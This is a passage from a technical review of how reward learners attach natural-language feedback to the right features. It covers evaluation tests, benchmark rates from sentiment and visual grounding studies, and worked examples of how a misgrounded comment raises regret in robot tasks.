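This means that the comment and the change point in roughly the same direction. To learn a person's reward, the system adds ψ to the φ of the trajectory the person has just seen. The sum represents an imaginary improved trajectory, and a third network learns to score it above the original and above the trajectories that other comments would have produced. If the ψ for "move farther from the stove" points towards moving more slowly, the learned reward will be higher for slower movement, and no weight or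 mask will show the mistake.

On new trajectories and sentences, the inequality held in 84.9% of cases in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure only whether the direction matches, so a network can score well while attaching comments to the wrong feature. For example, if it treats "farther from the bottle" as "higher", and height and distance to the bottle change in the same direction in 85% of test pairs, it will be right 85% of the time on those comments. Some overlap between features is certain in the first environment, because distance to a cube is one feature and the researchers also used that distance to help measure another, success at lifting the cube. The score also counts errors that aren't misgrounding, such as taking "higher" for "lower".

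A noun-swap test would separate these cases. The researcher makes two copies of the learner and gives one "move farther from the laptop" and the other "move farther from the table". If the learner has named weights, the researcher checks which weight moved. Otherwise, the researcher compares the rewards for pairs of routes that differ in only one distance (the numbers are invented):

| Learner | Noun in the comment | Reward gained with 10 cm more from the laptop | Reward gained with 10 cm more from the table |
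|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Laptop | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sound | Table | 0 | 0.8 |
| Faulty | Laptop | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faulty | Table | 0 | 0.8 |

The faulty learner attaches the comment to the table whichever noun is used. Swapping "laptop" for "notebook" is a good control because it should change nothing. The test needs no annotators, since the researcher chooses the noun and so knows what should change. It does need routes that differ in only one feature, which may be hard to construct on a real arm, and it can't test comments such as "good job" that contain no relevant noun. There doesn't seem to be a published noun-swap test of a reward learner, though Yang and colleagues had most of what the test requires, including the intended feature of every simulated comment.

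The disturbance test instead changes something that shouldn't affect the reward. Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the irrelevant entries of their robot's state, repeated this five times and measured how much the reward varied. It varied less for their Masked IRL learner than for one trained without masks, partly because Masked IRL training already penalises such variation.

The size of the variation means little on its own because it depends on the scale of the weights. For example, a reward might have a correct weight of 2 on distance to the laptop and a mistaken weight of 0.5 on distance to the table. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in the table distance then produces a reward variance of 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025. Multiplying both weights by 10 raises this variance to 0.25 without changing any of the robot's choices. A fairer measure divides it by the reward variance that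 the same noise in the laptop distance would produce. This ratio is 0.0625 in both cases.

The test should also disturb relevant features, because a learner whose reward never varies would pass a test that disturbed only irrelevant ones. The noise should be realistic. Nine of the 19 numbers in Hwang and colleagues' task describe the rotation of the arm's end, and adding independent noise to them produces rotations that can't exist. A learner's response to those may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a normal kitchen.

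### Evidence from reviews and pictures

The largest tests of similar skills come from outside reward learning. Aspect-based sentiment analysis, which Sumers and colleagues borrowed from the analysis of customer reviews, requires a program to find both the target of an opinion and its sentiment.

Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Is All You Need*, tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on five sets of English reviews. They had it list the elements of each opinion in every possible order, then took a majority vote among its five most confident answers. On a standard set of restaurant reviews from 2015, this method gave an F1 of 0.409 with no examples in the prompt and 0.705 with 100. The same model fine-tuned on about a thousand labelled reviews reached 0.724.

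These scores understate how often the model found the right subject, because an answer counted only if the category, the sentiment and the exact phrase from the review were all correct. In Donhauser and colleagues' study, with examples labelled by an expert, Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 0.634 when it also had to find the phrase and 0.863 when the category and sentiment were enough.

Results are much worse on less standard texts. *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with reference labels for 200 reviews of the Pashupatinath Temple in Nepal. The model had to decide which of nine aspects were present in each review, and its precision was 54.8% and its recall 52.5%. When the model and the reference labels both marked an aspect, they agreed on its sentiment 79.4% of the time, so identifying the aspect was harder than judging the sentiment. Based on these figures,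 about 74% of the 1,800 yes-or-no decisions were correct, which looks much better than an F1 of 0.54.

GPT-5.2 did even worse in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), with an F1 of 0.25 on 1,000 artificial reviews. Its recall was 0.31, which implies a precision of about 0.21, so roughly four in five of the aspects it reported were not in the reference. Models from other companies had similar scores. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the older, smaller Gemma 3 probably comes mostly from differences in the aspect lists, scoring rules and labels, since it seems unlikely that GPT-5.2 understands reviews so much less well. Artificial reviews also may not clearly express the aspects in their labels.

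Tests of finding objects in pictures vary just as widely. *RefCOCO*, the classic test, gives a model a short description and has it mark the object. The comparison in *ReferFlow* (2026) includes these scores for Qwen3.5 27B, an open Chinese model:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.5% |
| Ref-Adv | 66.7% |
| GroundingME | 42.2% |

*Ref-Adv* (2026) explains that the classic test is easy because its descriptions average about three words and most pictures contain only one other object that the model could confuse with the right one. Longer descriptions don't necessarily make the task harder, because with so few alternatives the model can ignore most of the words.

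*RefBench-PRO* (2025) found that most models mark something even when the described object is absent. A learner without a "none of these" option makes a similar error when it assigns a comment to the least bad feature. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), which uses conversations between people and robots, found that models reliably recognise ambiguous wording but fail when the ambiguity lies in the scene. For example, "Mind the phone" is clearly worded but ambiguous if there are two phones on the table, so a robot that asks questions only about vague wording would not ask which phone was meant.

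In natural conversation, people also refer to objects with pronouns and phrases like "the yellowish thing". *MM-Conv* (2026) collected 4,211 such expressions from conversations in 3D scenes. Accuracy rose by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the type of expression, when the system first worked out from the conversation what the speaker meant and then looked for the object. Finding the right object is only part of grounding. A robot that finds the right mug still has to decide whether the comment concerns its distance, height or angle.

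### Published rates

The table includes figures from earlier sections for comparison. Only the FLEX row gives error rates; in all the others, higher is better.

| Source | Task | Learner | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, 2021 | Collecting shapes | Small classifier | Form of the message (F1) | 0.86 |
| Lin and colleagues, 2022 | Booking flights | BERT | Best of three new flights | 59.1% |
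| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Moving a simulated arm | T5 and a trajectory network | Direction of the change | 84.9%, 82.9% |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2025 | Carrying a mug, incomplete commands | GPT-5 | Intended command among the answers | 76.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues, 2025 | Carrying a mug, clear commands | GPT-4o | Entries in the mask (F1) | 0.88 |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, October 2026 | Avoiding a stove on a grid | GPT-4o (FLEX) | Wrong edits, by operation | 3.8% to 8.6% |
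| Donhauser and colleagues, May 2026 | German restaurant reviews | Gemma 3 27B | Category and sentiment (F1) | 0.86 |
| Hellwig and colleagues, May 2026 | English restaurant reviews | Gemma 4 31B | Phrase, category and sentiment (F1) | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage*, October 2026 | Temple reviews | GPT-4o | Aspects present (F1) | 0.54 |
| *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, May 2026 | Artificial education reviews | GPT-5.2 | Aspects present (F1) | 0.25 |
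| *ReferFlow*, October 2026 | Finding objects in pictures | Qwen3.5 27B | Right object marked | 42.2% to 92.5% |

An average of these numbers would be meaningless because they count different things, from whole commands to single entries in a mask. An F1 score also can't be converted into a share of misgrounded comments without the underlying answers. The chance level differs too, at 33% for the flights and 50% for the direction of a change. The average would also depend on which tests were included, since the same model scores 50 points lower on GroundingME than on RefCOCO.

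All of the learners predate the strongest models of December 2026. The first three rows use either methods that predate modern chatbots or small language models from the same period. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it was already old when the two studies that tested it appeared in October 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are the most recent models in the table, and none of them was learning a reward.

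## What a wrong attachment does to the learned reward and behaviour

A misgrounded comment leaves the learner with wrong weights, but the owner only loses something if those weights lead the robot to a worse choice. Regret measures this loss as the true reward of the best available option minus the true reward of the option the robot picks using its learned weights.

Suppose a comment should have raised the weight of feature i by d, but the learner raised the weight of feature j instead. The weight error e (learned weights minus true weights) is then −d for i, +d for j and 0 for every other feature. Let w be the true weights and Φ a route's feature totals, such as its distance to the laptop. The robot picks the route with the highest learned score, so

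(w + e)·Φ(chosen) ≥ (w + e)·Φ(best)

Rearranging this gives an upper limit on the regret:

regret = w·Φ(best) − w·Φ(chosen) ≤ e·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(best))

For the error above, the limit is d times the difference in Φⱼ − Φᵢ between the chosen route and the best one. If Φⱼ − Φᵢ is the same on every route, the wrong attachment adds the same constant to every score and does not change which route the robot chooses. If Φⱼ − Φᵢ varies between routes, the robot favours routes with a lot of feature j and little of feature i.

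For example, suppose the true weights are +2 on distance to the laptop and −1 on the length of the route, and the learner has put the +2 on distance to the table. Route A is 1.0 m long and passes 0.2 m from the laptop. Route B is 1.2 m long and passes 0.7 m from it. Their true scores are −0.6 and 0.2, so B is better. The laptop stays where it is while the owner moves the table:

| Position of the table | Distance to table (A, B) | Learned score (A, B) | Choice | Regret |
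|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right by the laptop | 0.2 m, 0.7 m | −0.6, 0.2 | B | 0 |
| Slightly to one side | 0.3 m, 0.6 m | −0.4, 0.0 | B | 0 |
| Across the room | 0.9 m, 0.3 m | 0.8, −0.6 | A | 0.8 |

The weight error is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the features already differ slightly, but not enough to change the choice. In the third, the limit is 2 × [(0.9 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.7)] = 2.2, well above the actual regret of 0.8. If the table is across the room one day in ten, the average regret is only 0.08 per trip, and the owner may not notice the problem for a long time.

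Correlation between features hides the error only when the learner substitutes one feature for another. If the learner instead keeps the +2 on the laptop and adds another +2 on the table, the learned reward weights distance twice as heavily as it should while the two stand together. The robot would then choose a 1.8 m detour that stays 0.9 m away from both (learned score 1.8, true score 0) over route B (learned score 1.6, true score 0.2), for a regret of 0.2. A learner that ignored the comment would take route A, for a regret of 0.8.

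### Penalising the feature the speaker meant

In the shape-collecting game, one misread message can lead the pragmatic learner to make two errors. After each message, Sumers and colleagues have the learner update a second time, with a sentiment of −30 for all the features the message didn't mention. If the learner attaches the message to the wrong feature, it also treats the feature the teacher meant as unmentioned and lowers that feature's weight.

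Suppose a teacher types "pink circles are good", with a sentiment of +13, and the learner attaches this to blue squares. The size of the second update depends on a detail that the paper leaves open. In the first update, the program scales the target list f so that its entries add up to 1, but Sumers and colleagues don't say whether it also does this in the second. If f simply has a 1 for each of the eight unmentioned kinds of object, each of them loses 30 × 25 / (8 × 25 + 0.5) = 3.7 points:

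| Learner | Grounding | Pink circles | Blue squares | Error in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Right | 12.7 | 0 | – |
| Literal | Wrong | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Pragmatic | Right | 12.7 | −3.7 | – |
| Pragmatic | Wrong | −3.7 | 12.7 | 16.5 |

The last column compares each learner with what it would have learned from the right grounding. The penalty makes the error about 30% larger. If the program does scale f in the second update, each unmentioned kind loses 25.9 points and the error grows to 38.6, three times the literal learner's. The smaller figure fits better with the paper's description of the weights as "gradually decaying".

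The pragmatic learner still scored higher than the literal one in the game, so its assumptions about speakers helped there. But the researchers tested the penalty only together with the assumption that neutral messages mean approval, and only in a game where the word lists covered nearly everything people said. If words were matched to features less reliably, the penalty would fall on the intended feature more often.

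### Deleting an input or discouraging its use

A learner with a mask can set the irrelevant inputs to zero, or it can keep them and discourage the reward network from using them. Hwang and colleagues compare the two approaches in their mug-carrying task. Their own method, Masked IRL, keeps the inputs and trains the network to minimise

misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when noise disturbs the masked entries

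where λ sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose the true weight on distance to the laptop is 2, but the mask wrongly marks that distance as irrelevant. Deleting the input fixes its effective weight at 0, however many demonstrations the learner sees. A simplified learner that uses the penalty instead has a misfit of (weight − 2)². The noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it changes the reward by half the weight on average. The learner therefore minimises (weight − 2)² + λ × weight / 2, which gives a weight of 2 − λ/4, or 1.75 when λ = 1. The weight falls to 0, as it does under deletion, only when λ reaches 8.

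Deleting the laptop's position from the inputs can also lead the network to substitute another feature. The demonstrations still curve around the laptop, so the network will fit that curve using the remaining inputs, such as the person's position.

In the simulated experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained the networks on 40 preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 new ones, using clear commands. They ran both approaches with perfect masks, derived from the true preferences, and with masks from GPT-4o. The baseline was an earlier type of network that receives the command but no mask. They measured win rate, the share of route pairs in which the learned reward gives the better route a higher score.

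With perfect masks, both Masked IRL and deletion beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL still matched or beat the baseline, while deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL outperformed the earlier approach by up to 15% in relative terms. To match Masked IRL, deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations and the baseline up to 4.7 times as many.

Hwang and colleagues think deletion did badly because GPT-4o's masks removed inputs that mattered. This is plausible but a little surprising, because in their separate test with clear commands about a single feature, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant entry. The commands in this experiment could cover up to five features, so GPT-4o may have left some out of its masks. It also produced a new mask for each demonstration, so the deleted inputs could differ between demonstrations of the same preference.

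The researchers then tested the simulation-trained networks on a physical arm without further training. Two experts had guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. For each test preference, regret was the difference in true reward between the best route in a fixed set and the route with the highest learned reward. Masked IRL's average regret was 59.4% lower than the baseline's with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks from GPT-4o.

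Masked IRL had 40.6% of the baseline's regret with perfect masks and 55.2% with GPT-4o's, so mask errors increased its regret by roughly 36%. This estimate covers every kind of mask error, including extra entries that look harmless. Most of the regret remained even with perfect masks, so something other than grounding caused it. The percentages also don't measure how much closer the mug came to a laptop.

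### A language reward that slowed learning

In all of these comparisons, masks from a language model helped at least a little when the learner used them carefully. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) reports a case in which a language reward was worse than none. In that study, a program learns to play parts of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It normally gets a reward only for reaching a goal, which makes learning slow, so the researchers add small bonuses for following an instruction such as "climb down the ladder". A neural network calculates the bonuses by estimating how well the program's actions match the instruction, based on how often it has used each action so far.

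On average, the bonuses worked well. After 500,000 steps, the program had completed 1,529 successful episodes with them and 903 without. Across 15 tasks, learning was significantly faster in 11 and significantly slower in one. To find out why, the researchers calculated how strongly the language reward rose with the use of each action. The first row of the table is from a task where the method worked, and the other three rows show the instructions for the task where it failed.

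| Instruction | Down | Jump | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "climb down the ladder" | 0.07 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| "Jump once then down" | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| "go down the rope and to the bottom" | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| "jump once and climb down the stick" | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

For "Jump once then down", the reward rose as much with moving left as with moving down, and hardly at all with jumping. Goyal and colleagues suggest that correlated features in the training data made "jump" hard for the network to learn, because players usually jump while moving left or right and people describe all of these moves with similar words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction about the rope doesn't mention jumping, and its reward also rose more with moving left or right than with moving down.

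The damage was limited because the bonuses only supplement the game's own reward. Each bonus is the change in the match score from one step to the next, so the program can't keep collecting it by repeating an action. Goyal and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form don't change which behaviour is optimal, though a wrong attachment can still waste training time. Consistent with this, none of the 15 tasks had a significantly worse final policy. If a coffee robot gets its whole reward from comments, a wrong attachment can change which behaviour is optimal.

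Random errors seem to matter less than systematic ones. In a different task, the bonuses still helped even when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the match score. But a network that consistently rewards moving left for "jump" pushes the program in the same wrong direction at every step.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a later study, examined rewards from models that judge whether behaviour matches an instruction. It found that rewarding the wrong behaviour slowed learning and did more harm than leaving out the instruction reward. For this kind of learner, attaching feedback to the wrong feature would therefore be worse than not using the feedback.

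### Weight error, win rate and regret

Studies of reward learning measure the damage in different ways, and the results can point in opposite directions. Suppose the owner cares only about distance to the laptop, with a weight of +2. One learner has put the +2 on the table instead. The other has the right weight on the laptop but has also put +1 on distance to the person. They choose among five routes:

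| Route | Laptop | Table | Person | True reward | Learner with the table | Learner with the extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 0.2 m | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.10 m | 1.4 m | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The weight error below is the scaled measure that Abi Nader and colleagues use, where 0 is a perfect score.

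| | Weight error | Win rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with the table | 0.67 | 40% | 0 |
| Learner with the extra person | 0.07 | 90% | 1.0 |

The learner with the table ranks fewer than half of the pairs of routes correctly, but it still picks the best route because all its mistakes are among routes it doesn't take. The other learner gets only one pair wrong, but that mistake leads it to choose a worse route over the best one.

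Regret is closest to what the owner cares about, but it depends on the test routes. If the owner moved the table, the first learner could easily have the higher regret. Weight error doesn't depend on the test routes, so it can reveal that a learner has substituted one feature for another even while the two still coincide. But it doesn't account for how much each feature varies, and it changes with a feature's units, such as from degrees to radians. Win rate counts a pair of nearly equal routes the same as a pair that differs greatly.

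A good win rate can be very misleading, as it was in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, and research on reward models for language models has found similar problems. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy is related to the regret of the language model that uses it, but that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different regret. The relationship was stronger when the reward model only picked the best of several answers than when researchers used it for further training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ from those the language model produces during training. This would be like testing a coffee robot's learned reward on routes the robot would never take.

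A win rate could also give more weight to harmful errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training, since some are harmless or even helpful. Measures that account for this usually predicted a language model's final performance better than measures that didn't. The approach isn't specific to language models, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is only possible in experiments that assign preferences.

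### Whether later comments repair the error

Suppose the literal learner has wrongly attached +13 to blue squares, which are actually worth nothing. If the teacher then repeats "pink circles are good" and the learner gets it right, the weight for pink circles rises to 12.7, but the weight for blue squares stays where it is. Only comments that the learner attaches to blue squares can lower it. Neutral ones, such as "blue squares don't matter" with a sentiment of 0, do so slowly:

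| Correct comments about blue squares | Weight for blue squares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.3 |

The regression averages all the comments about a feature, so it dilutes a mistake but never discards it. A repeated mistake is harder to correct. After the learner wrongly attaches five comments to blue squares, the weight is 12.9 (standard deviation 0.3), and one correct comment lowers it only to 10.8.

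A person would usually respond to the mistake by saying "no, I meant the pink ones", and a learner that kept a record of its updates could then undo the mistaken update entirely. To do this, it must connect the new comment with the earlier one. For physical corrections, *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that earlier methods for learning during a task compare each correction only with the robot's previous behaviour. The paper's own method learns from the whole sequence of corrections.

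The most direct evidence on repair with real users also comes from physical corrections. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, 12 people taught a robot arm how to carry a cup. In one task the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Pushing the arm down tends to tilt the cup, so a robot that updates every weight at once may learn a tilt that the person then has to undo. The study compared such a robot with one that follows the one-feature rule, updating only the weight of the feature that changed the most.

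The one-feature robot made significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction, for both height and angle. Participants also felt less need to undo what it had learned, although they didn't find its mistakes significantly easier to undo. When both features needed correcting, its final weights were closer to the true ones and its final regret was lower. The other robot's weights moved away from the true ones for part of the session before later corrections brought them back. So people used later corrections to repair some of the damage instead of teaching the robot something new.

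The one-feature rule did less well when only the height was wrong. It protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot ended up significantly further from the ideal height. This may be because a push meant to correct the height doesn't do so if the robot attaches it to the angle.

The two measures of regret in this study also gave different results. The rule reduced the regret of the final learned reward in the harder task, but it had no significant overall effect on the regret of the robot's motion while people were correcting it. It didn't significantly reduce the time people spent on corrections or the force they used, either.

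The evidence from language feedback is mixed. In the driving simulations by Abi Nader and colleagues, the average weight error fell below 0.25 by the third intervention, while the versions without the language model's proposed weight changes stayed above 0.40. But in FLEX's sequences of five comments, the competing methods got worse as comments accumulated. One likely reason is that the simulated drivers always talked about the cone, while the relevant feature in FLEX's sequences kept changing. The most direct test would be to plant a wrong attachment on purpose and count how many comments it takes to remove it, but neither experiment did this.
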